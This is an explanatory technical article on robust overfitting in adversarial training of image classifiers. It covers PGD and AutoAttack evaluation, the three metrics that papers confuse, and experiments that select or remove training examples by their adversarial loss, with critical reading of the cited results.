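# Selecting small-loss examples to reduce robust overfitting in adversarial training

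## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool them. During training, the network sees altered images in place of the originals and learns to classify them correctly. The method is among the few defences that have remained effective, but it is prone to robust overfitting: past a certain point, more training keeps improving robustness on the training images while robustness on new images falls. One proposed remedy is to train mainly on examples whose loss under attack is small, on the theory that harder examples cause the overfitting. Other researchers hold nearly the opposite view, that small-loss examples cause it.

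### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The vulnerability became known in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They searched for the perturbation that most increased the network's error, and found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to generate such inputs and trained a network on them.

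Take an image x with correct label y, and a classifier f with parameters θ that gives each class k a score. If the classifier gets x right, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

$$\arg\max_k f_\theta(x+\delta)_k \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here δ is the perturbation, with one entry for every colour value in the image, and the first condition means that the highest-scoring class is no longer y. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ, and its limit ε is the perturbation budget. On images whose values run from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Some experiments instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, which permits larger changes to a few values.

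Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into an optimisation problem with two nested parts. On a training set of n examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss ℓ measures how badly the classifier does on one example. It is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation δ_i that makes the loss on image x_i as large as possible. This worst-case loss is called the example's adversarial loss. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who adjusts θ to make the average adversarial loss small.

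Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript t counts the steps. The gradient ∇ₓℓ describes how the loss changes with a small change in each colour value, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection Π clips any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε, and implementations also keep the pixels within their valid range. If an entry is at 7/255 and its gradient is positive, a step of 2/255 takes it to 9/255, and the projection brings it back to 8/255. Ten such steps can take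 an entry from any starting point to either end of the permitted range.

In each training step, the attack perturbs every image in a small batch against the current parameters, and the optimiser updates the parameters once on the perturbed images. The next batch gets a new attack against the updated parameters. This takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Each step already produces the current adversarial loss of every example in the batch, so selecting examples by that loss adds little computation.

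### The usual experiment and how researchers score it

Most of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from one set-up, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with small variations. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, usually used in its "pre-activation" variant. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the full recipe, which runs for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and uses a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Random crops and horizontal flips vary the images. Robust overfitting typically starts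 just after the first drop in the learning rate.

Networks are scored by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under a stated attack. This is an upper bound, since the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues had grounds for trusting PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers.

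PGD overestimated the robustness of many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes, so the attack has no useful direction to follow. Dividing the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but on one published CIFAR-10 model it made PGD effective again. Robustness of this kind, which disappears under a better attack, is called gradient masking.

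Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size; one maximises the cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not gradients. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, the figure fell by more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard check, although papers still report 20-step PGD (PGD-20) alongside it.

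### What Rice, Wong and Kolter found

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for too long substantially reduces robust test accuracy under adversarial training, although long training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robustness on the training data kept improving. They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a Wide ResNet, a much larger network than ResNet-18, so they are not directly comparable with ResNet-18 results.

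| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

"Best" is the highest test accuracy during training, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs. The ImageNet row warrants some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its final accuracy varied widely between epochs. Under ℓ2 attacks, the drop on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

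Neither the abrupt learning-rate cut nor excessive network size explains robust overfitting. With smoother schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly but still declined, and the best checkpoints were worse. On SVHN, where the initial learning rate was lower, the decline began before any cut. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, but the gap between their best and final checkpoints remained. Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the decline either, since on CIFAR-10 it rose by half a point between the best checkpoint and the end of training.

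This work led to a simple remedy, early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on data outside the training set. Choosing the checkpoint by test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also chose one using 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18, that checkpoint reached 53.1% robust test accuracy, close to the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

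Early stopping became the baseline to beat because of a comparison with TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty when the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images differ. Its inventors reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues used the same architecture and a 20-step PGD attack of the same design, stopped plain adversarial training early, and got 57.7%. TRADES also depended on an early checkpoint, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they ran it to completion. Much of the apparent algorithmic progress was therefore due to when people stopped training. None of the other remedies they tried, used alone, did better than early stopping, and only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping gave a clear gain.

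Early stopping avoids robust overfitting but does not explain what the network learns in later epochs that makes it less robust on new images, or which examples it learns this from. These two questions motivate selecting examples by loss.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

In Yu and colleagues' baseline experiment, a ResNet-18 trained with plain adversarial training lost robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and its last. Under PGD-20, its accuracy fell from 52.29% to 44.43%, a drop of 7.86 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, it fell from 47.99% to 42.08%, a drop of 5.91 points. On 10,000 test images, the AutoAttack drop means that the network correctly classified about 590 fewer images under attack. Results varied by less than 0.6 points across five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

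Papers on robust overfitting report three different things, sometimes under the same name. Write R_train(t) and R_test(t) for robust accuracy on the training and test data after epoch t, with T the last epoch and t* the epoch of the best checkpoint. Then:

- the robust generalisation gap is R_train(T) − R_test(T);
- the drop from best to last checkpoint is R_test(t*) − R_test(T);
- the final test robustness is R_test(T) itself.

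Strictly speaking, robust overfitting is the second of these, a fall in test robustness during training. A network can have a large generalisation gap without this fall if its test robustness levels off while its training robustness keeps rising. Only the final test robustness measures how well the finished network will withstand an attack.

An invented example shows how far they can come apart. Suppose that plain adversarial training and some new method, B, give these results under the same attack:

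| | Training, last epoch | Test, best checkpoint | Test, last checkpoint | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 88% | 50% | 42% | 46 | 8 |
| Method B | 48% | 43% | 42% | 6 | 1 |

Measured by the gap and the drop, Method B nearly eliminates robust overfitting, cutting the gap from 46 points to 6 and the drop from 8 points to 1. Yet its final network is exactly as robust as the plain one, and 8 points less robust than the plain one with early stopping. B reduces the gap and the drop only by fitting the training data less well and peaking lower. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a gap and a drop of zero, because its robust accuracy is 10% on both training and test data at every epoch.

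A selection method that ignores the hardest training examples will usually have lower robust accuracy on the training set. Some narrowing of the gap between training and test robust accuracy is therefore almost automatic, and is little evidence of better robustness on new images. The fair comparison is between the method's test robustness and that of the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training, chosen on validation data and scored with a strong attack.

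Real methods can fail in the same way. Yu and colleagues built a variant of adversarial training that scales up the loss of small-loss examples, mainly to test their explanation of robust overfitting. Its robustness under PGD-20 looked very high, at 56.90% at the best checkpoint and 56.87% at the last. Under AutoAttack, its robustness also fell little between the two checkpoints, by 1.19 points against the baseline's 5.91, but it ended at 26.93%, some 15 points below plain adversarial training. They attribute this to loss-scaled networks being sensitive to attacks that rescale the scores.

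### Where the effect still appears

Robust overfitting still occurs with newer architectures and optimisers. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With stochastic gradient descent, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 45.81% at its best checkpoint to 41.73% at its last, and that of a transformer with 303 million parameters fell from 34.26% to 25.61%. On ImageNet, where they trained against two kinds of perturbation at once, robust accuracy fell from 22.22% to 8.40%. However, one wide convolutional network trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, had marginally higher robust accuracy at the end of training than at its selected checkpoint. They still recommend early stopping for both optimisers.

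Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports severe robust overfitting at the larger ones and a much fainter effect at 2/255. In adversarial distillation, where a student network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher, overfitting also depends on the teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that a teacher saved at its best epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the same teacher from the last epoch made it worse.

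Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs in networks trained against a fast single-step attack. In one run in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the network continued to resist the single-step attack. Testing with a stronger attack on the training images reveals this failure immediately, but it does not reveal robust overfitting, in which the network withstands the attack on its training images and fails on new ones.

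The other effect occurs in vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images to written descriptions. Adversarial prompt tuning adapts such a model by training a short sequence of vectors in the text prompt on perturbed images. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that as tuning continued, the loss under attack stayed level or fell on new images of the training classes, but rose on classes left out of the tuning. They call this "robust generalization overfitting" and distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which test robustness declines on the classes the network trained on.

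## How training examples are selected by their loss

Early stopping ends training for every example at once, whereas selection by loss continues training but reduces or removes the influence of the examples with the highest adversarial loss. The idea comes from two older lines of work that did not concern adversarial attacks, one that adds hard examples as training proceeds and one that removes them.

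### From self-paced learning to the small-loss rule

In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy examples first and on harder ones later, in an order that someone has fixed beforehand. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the model's own losses set the order. At each round they solve

$$\min_{w,\;v\in\{0,1\}^n}\; r(w)+\sum_{i=1}^n v_i f_i(w)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i .$$

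Here w stands for the model's parameters, f_i(w) is the loss on example i, and r(w) is a penalty on extreme parameter values. Each v_i determines whether example i is included. Including it adds f_i to the total and subtracts 1/K, which lowers the total exactly when f_i is below 1/K. The algorithm sets the v_i for the current parameters, improves the parameters for the current v_i, and then divides K by 1.3, which raises the threshold. It continues until every example is included, so the last rounds train on all the data. Self-paced learning was meant to keep the optimiser out of poor local minima. In 40 runs on a language task, it reached a significantly better value of the objective than the standard algorithm in 11 runs and a significantly worse one in one run.

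Research on wrong labels reversed the schedule. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained networks on data in which they had corrupted up to half of the labels, and took a small loss as a sign that a label was correct. In epoch T, their method updates on only a fraction R(T) of each batch, the part with the smallest losses:

$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right).$$

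Han and colleagues set τ to the share of wrong labels, which they assumed was known, and T_k to 10 epochs. With 45% of labels wrong, the method starts with the whole batch and keeps only 55% by epoch 10. A single network that chose its own examples would compound its mistakes, so they trained two networks, each updating on the examples the other had selected. When 45% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were switched to one particular wrong class, ordinary training reached 56.52% test accuracy and co-teaching reached 87.63%. When 20% were switched at random, co-teaching raised accuracy less, from 94.05% to 97.25%, and a method that estimates the pattern of label errors reached 98.80%.

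This small-loss rule works only if networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, the network was consistently right or consistently wrong on many examples. With random noise in place of the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later memorise the rest. Networks trained on noise also had far more validation points at which a small perturbation changed the prediction, which links memorisation to adversarial vulnerability.

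Applying the rule to adversarial training requires a further assumption, because few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) inspected the images that networks had most trouble learning under attack and found that label errors did not account for them. Most were ambiguous or fitted their label poorly. Dropping such images makes sense only if a network under attack has to memorise them to fit them, as it does with wrongly labelled images.

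### The weighted objective

Write ℓ_i(θ) for the adversarial loss of example i. Selection replaces the plain average in the adversarial training objective with a weighted one:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

Plain adversarial training sets every weight v_i to 1. Selection methods use one of three rules:

- a threshold, where v_i is 1 if ℓ_i < λ and 0 otherwise, which is the self-paced rule with λ = 1/K;
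- a fixed fraction, where v_i is 1 for a set share of each batch, those with the smallest losses, and 0 for the others;
- a smooth weight that falls as the loss rises, such as v_i = exp(−ℓ_i/c), where the constant c controls how steeply it falls.

A fixed loss threshold selects more examples as losses fall during training. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on every image, so a threshold of 1 would select nothing and training could not begin without a warm-up. Selecting a fixed fraction always drops the same number of examples, even from a batch that the network already classifies well. The smooth rule never excludes an example. With c = 1 and the cross-entropy loss, it weights each example by the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

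The objective does not require the weights to favour small losses. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off*, compare the self-paced threshold with the focal loss, which weights an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a positive constant. This weight grows with the loss, so it favours hard examples, which they point out contradicts the self-paced strategy.

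### One training step

Small-loss selection adds two operations to an ordinary adversarial training step. After the attack, it scores each image by its adversarial loss, then turns the scores into weights. The update uses the weighted average loss and treats the weights as constants.

The table works through an invented batch of six images. The percentages are each image's share of the total weight.

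| Image | Adversarial loss | Plain training | Threshold, λ = 1 | Keep 4 of 6 | Smooth, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 25% | 37.1% |
| B | 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 0.9 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 25% | 18.4% |
| D | 1.4 | 16.7% | 0 | 25% | 11.2% |
| E | 2.3 | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| F | 3.6 | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Weighted average loss | | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

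The network gives the correct class for image F a probability of under 3%, which is worse than an even guess among ten classes. In plain training, F contributes 40% of the batch's total loss. The smooth rule cuts that share to about 7%, and the other two rules cut it to zero. Every rule also lowers the weighted average loss before the network has learned anything, so a lower training loss doesn't show that selection is working.

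Selection comes after the attack, so dropping E and F does not save the time spent attacking them. It saves only the time needed to update on them, which is small. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, updated on only half of each batch and cut the training time of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 2%. They did the reverse of small-loss selection, keeping the half with the largest losses from a mixture of clean and attacked images. Robust accuracy was close to that of training on the full batch, although they tested it with PGD and not a stronger attack.

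### Dropping both ends of the ranking

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, use a rank-based loss that drops examples at both extremes. They sort the n adversarial losses from largest to smallest, discard the m largest and the n − k smallest, and minimise the average of those that remain:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}(\theta),$$

where ℓ_[i] is the i-th largest loss. They discard the largest losses as probable outliers, such as mislabelled images. They discard the smallest because these mostly come from groups that the training set already represents well, and removing them gives rarer groups more influence. In the batch above, m = 1 and k = 5 would remove F and A and train on the other four.

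Sorting the whole training set at every step would be impractical, so Hu and colleagues replace the ranking with two extra variables, λ and λ̂, which training adjusts along with the network. Up to terms that do not involve the network, each example's loss becomes

$$\min\big(\max(\ell_i-\lambda,\,0),\ \hat\lambda\big).$$

This function is flat below λ, rises between λ and λ + λ̂, and is flat again above λ + λ̂. The gradient is zero where the function is flat, so examples with losses in those ranges don't change the network. The method therefore in effect applies two moving thresholds, which settle where they exclude the intended numbers of examples.

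With uncorrupted labels, the method improved only slightly on plain adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 33.34% to 33.46% for a small network on CIFAR-10, and from 25.46% to 27.22% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Part of these gains may come from tuning, because k and m were chosen by grid search. Under AutoAttack, the method reached 23.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.06% for plain adversarial training, and 12.22% on CIFAR-100, compared with 9.89%, though these accuracy levels match those of the runs with corrupted labels.

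Hu and colleagues also compared selection during training with removing the large-loss examples once beforehand and running plain adversarial training on the rest. With 30% of CIFAR-100 labels randomised and a perturbation budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 21.35% with selection during training and 17.31% with prior removal. Prior removal can discard good examples by mistake, and those examples then stay out of training.

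### Scoring an example by its record

An example's current adversarial loss is measured at a single moment, and it varies with the random crop, the random start of the attack and, most of all, the stage of training. Suppose that a network misclassifies an image under attack in 150 of 200 epochs, then memorises it, so that its loss is 0.1 by epoch 190. A rule based on current loss would then keep this image, although it is one of the hardest in the training set. Several researchers therefore score examples over a whole training run.

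Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average an example's adversarial loss over all epochs and convert the average L̄ into a percentile:

$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big),$$

where x̃ is an example drawn at random from the same set. An image with a higher average loss than 45,000 of the 50,000 training images scores about 0.9. (The sample images printed in the paper carry values that run the other way, near 1 for the easiest.)

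Dong and colleagues count correct classifications instead. Their learning stability is the share of the T training epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly:

$$s(x)=\frac1T\,\big|\{t: f_t(x+\delta)=y\}\big|.$$

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accumulates each image's 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If this total is computed on the same attacked images over the same T epochs as learning stability s, it equals T(1 − s), so it ranks the images in the reverse order. An image that the network got wrong in 150 of 200 epochs has a learning stability of 0.25 and an accumulated loss of 150.

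| Score | Value for the hardest examples | Needs a full training run first |
|---|---|---|
| Current adversarial loss | High | No |
| Percentile of average loss (Liu and colleagues) | Near 1 | Yes |
| Learning stability (Dong and colleagues) | Near 0 | Yes |
| Accumulated 0-1 loss (Lee and colleagues) | Near the number of epochs | Yes |

The rankings are quite stable across training runs. Liu and colleagues measured how far an example's percentile moves, on average, between two runs. Two runs of the same ResNet-18 differed by 0.016, and the largest difference, between a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and a Wide ResNet trained for 200, was 0.036. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. Ranking by average 0-1 error instead of average loss gave a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.95. Dong and colleagues found consistent rankings across random starts, three adversarial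 training methods and three architectures, although the absolute values of learning stability varied a lot. They combined several runs to reduce the remaining noise in the ranking.

Changing the attack alters the ranking of images by difficulty more than changing the network does. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an image's difficulty percentile differed by 0.17 on average between ordinary training and PGD training, about half the difference expected between unrelated rankings. A ranking from ordinary training is therefore not a reliable guide to which images are hard under attack.

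Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why attacks affect hard examples more than easy ones. In such a classifier, an attack moves every example closer to the decision boundary by the same amount, but the logistic loss is much steeper near the boundary. If the attack reduces every margin by 1, the probability assigned to the wrong class rises from 2% to 5% for an easy example with a margin of 4, and from 27% to 50% for a hard one with a margin of 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, larger attack budgets also substantially increased the prediction errors on the 10,000 hardest images but barely changed those on the 10,000 easiest.

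A record-based score requires an extra run. In timings by Mendonça and colleagues, selecting by learning stability took 39,971 seconds in total, against 20,200 for plain adversarial training. The resulting ranking is also a fixed curriculum, and *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* notes that fixed curricula ignore feedback from the learner. Self-paced selection uses this feedback, but it cannot use prior knowledge and is prone to overfitting. For example, an image that the network has memorised will pass a test based on current loss.

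### Choosing what to perturb

Other researchers select examples to save computation. They attack only part of each batch and train on the remaining images unaltered, so every image still contributes to the update. They usually attack the images that seem most vulnerable, whereas small-loss selection drops the most vulnerable ones. They also have to score images before the attack, so they can't use the adversarial loss.

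*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacks only a quarter of the images in each batch. One version favours images with a small margin, the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. A second version favours images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. On CIFAR-10, the margin version reached 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. The gradient version reached 32.19%. Selection cut training time from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a saving of 22%, although the paper describes it as nearly a twofold reduction.

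The robustness figures may be unreliable. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in their set-up but report only PGD accuracies. In their test, a network with no adversarial training still classified 11.55% of attacked images correctly. A strong attack at this budget normally leaves close to none, so their 40-step attack may have been weaker than expected.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object to scoring an image only at its original position. They prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily small loss at a point and still change arbitrarily fast nearby. They use a two-class classifier whose score for the correct class is A at the chosen point and falls with slope n in one direction, while the other class always scores 0. With A = 5 the loss is below 0.007, but with n = 1,000 a step of just over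 0.005 flips the prediction. A selection rule based on loss or margin would not attack this point.

The proof shows that such points can exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also applies only to the loss on the clean image, because PGD searches the neighbourhood and would find the drop when computing the adversarial loss. The criticism is therefore much weaker against small-loss selection, which scores images after attacking them, than against methods that must choose images before the attack.

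As a remedy, Asante and colleagues compare the network's scores for an image x and for an augmented copy T(x), which they make by flipping, cropping, distorting or partly erasing the image:

$$\text{ALS}(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta}.$$

The small constant η prevents division by zero. The method attacks the images with the highest scores. The score provably never exceeds the network's steepest rate of change in a neighbourhood of the image, provided that the augmented copy lies within that neighbourhood. But a flip or a crop usually changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so the guarantee does not cover the neighbourhood that the attacker can reach.

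When only a fifth of each CIFAR-10 batch was attacked during training, the method reached 38.49% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 36.09% for attacking every example, 31.95% for attacking a random fifth and 31.92% for the margin rule. The margin rule therefore did no better than random choice, although Ye and colleagues had found that it did. These accuracies are all low for a ResNet-18, since Yu and colleagues' plain baseline reached 52.29% under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint. The results therefore do not show that partial attacks would match full adversarial training when the latter is well trained.

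Selecting examples by their loss cut training time on CIFAR-10 by 14%, from 18.73 minutes when attacking every image to 16.13. On CIFAR-100, it cut the time from 36.63 minutes to 15.95. The two datasets have the same number of images of the same size, so the longer baseline time on CIFAR-100 probably reflects some other difference between the runs. The margin rule took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, over five times as long as attacking every image.

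## Experiments suggesting that hard examples cause robust overfitting

Small-loss selection assumes that after test robustness peaks, a network in adversarial training learns mostly from hard examples, and that this makes test robustness fall. The best evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 in which researchers removed hard examples and checked whether test robustness still fell late in training. They ranked the images by their record over whole training runs, not by their loss at one step.

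### What the network learns while test robustness falls

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by difficulty percentile and trained a ResNet-18 on all of them for 200 epochs. Early in training, the average adversarial loss fell much faster in the easiest group than in the others. Late in training, the order reversed, and the loss fell fastest in the hardest group and the group between the 60th and 70th percentiles, while the robust error on the test set rose. They measured both the losses and the robust error with ten-step PGD, the attack used in training.

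They also measured the size of the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which earlier work had linked to features that survive an attack. At first the activations were much larger for easy images than for hard ones. In the late phase, the activations for hard images grew and closed much of the gap.

Lee and colleagues found the same timing in a Wide ResNet. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and test robust accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. Both changes were steeper with a larger perturbation budget. In ordinary training, the drop in the learning rate reduced test accuracy very little.

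The timing fits the theory but is weak evidence of cause. By epoch 100 the network has already fitted the easy images, so almost all further learning from the training set will be on the hard ones, whether or not they cause the overfitting. The lower learning rate also affects every example at once. Removing examples from the training set is a better test of cause.

### Removing the hardest images before training

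Dong and colleagues removed a growing share of the training images, either at random or hardest first, and each time trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the rest. The random removals controlled for training set size. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, and evaluated the networks with AutoAttack.

They used both plain adversarial training and TRADES, whose objective has two terms:

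$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes the difference D between the two predictions, with a weight β of 6 here. Plain adversarial training trains the network to match the label on the attacked image, whereas TRADES only trains it to keep its prediction steady under attack.

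On CIFAR-10, removing hard images eliminated the difference between the best and last checkpoints once about 30% of the training images were removed under plain adversarial training, and about 50% under TRADES. Overfitting was worse when fewer hard images were removed. Removing images at random left robust overfitting prominent at nearly every training-set size. The smaller training set therefore does not explain the result, and in most of machine learning, less training data would make overfitting worse.

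Removing hard images reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints without lowering the best accuracy much. With plain adversarial training, removing up to 40% of the images from CIFAR-10, 60% from CIFAR-100 or 50% from Tiny-ImageNet lowered robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by less than one percentage point, whereas removing images at random lowered it quickly. As a result, with 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, the final network was about as robust as an early-stopped network trained on the full dataset.

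It is less clear whether removing hard examples raises peak robust accuracy. The table shows how removing the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 affects robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy, all images | Clean accuracy, 20% removed | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
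| Plain | 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

At the usual budget, plain adversarial training gained 0.12 points, or 12 test images out of 10,000, which is too few to count as an improvement. TRADES gained more than a point but lost over three points of clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues say that removal is a way to study the problem and should not compete as a training method.

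The TRADES results also don't quite fit the paper's explanation. The paper suggests that TRADES already underfits hard images, because the network's prediction on a hard clean image is uncertain and so gives the attacked copy only a weak target. If so, TRADES should need less removal than plain adversarial training, but it needed more.

These experiments rank examples in only one way. Yu and colleagues instead removed examples based on their current loss and reached the opposite conclusion, that small-loss examples cause robust overfitting.

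### Removing them partway through

Removing hard examples before training affects all of training, including the early epochs when test robustness is still rising. To isolate the later phase, Lee and colleagues first trained a network on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 random ones until the learning rate dropped. They then continued training in three separate runs, using the full set, only the random images, or only the hard images. Test robust accuracy fell in both runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run that dropped them.

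All three runs are identical until the learning rate drops, so the difference must come from the images used afterwards. Halving the training set can't explain the difference, since the hard-only run also halved it and still declined. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that hard examples do damage late in training. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because at least half of its training set is hard by construction, compared with a fifth of CIFAR-10 by the same cut-off.

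On the full dataset, they compared networks trained with and without 10,000 of the 50,000 images:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest removed | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest removed | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Lee and colleagues do not say which attack or checkpoint they used for these figures. The attack was probably adaptive auto attack (A³), because the 51.80% matches their baseline under A³ elsewhere. A³ is a fast attack that, like AutoAttack, is meant to give reliable estimates of robustness. They used A³ and the best checkpoint for the related curves, which show the results of removing different shares of the images.

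Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points, while removing the same number of easy images lowered it by 2.09. However, removing the hard images also lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points, so they do help the network classify unseen images, though apparently not when those images are attacked.

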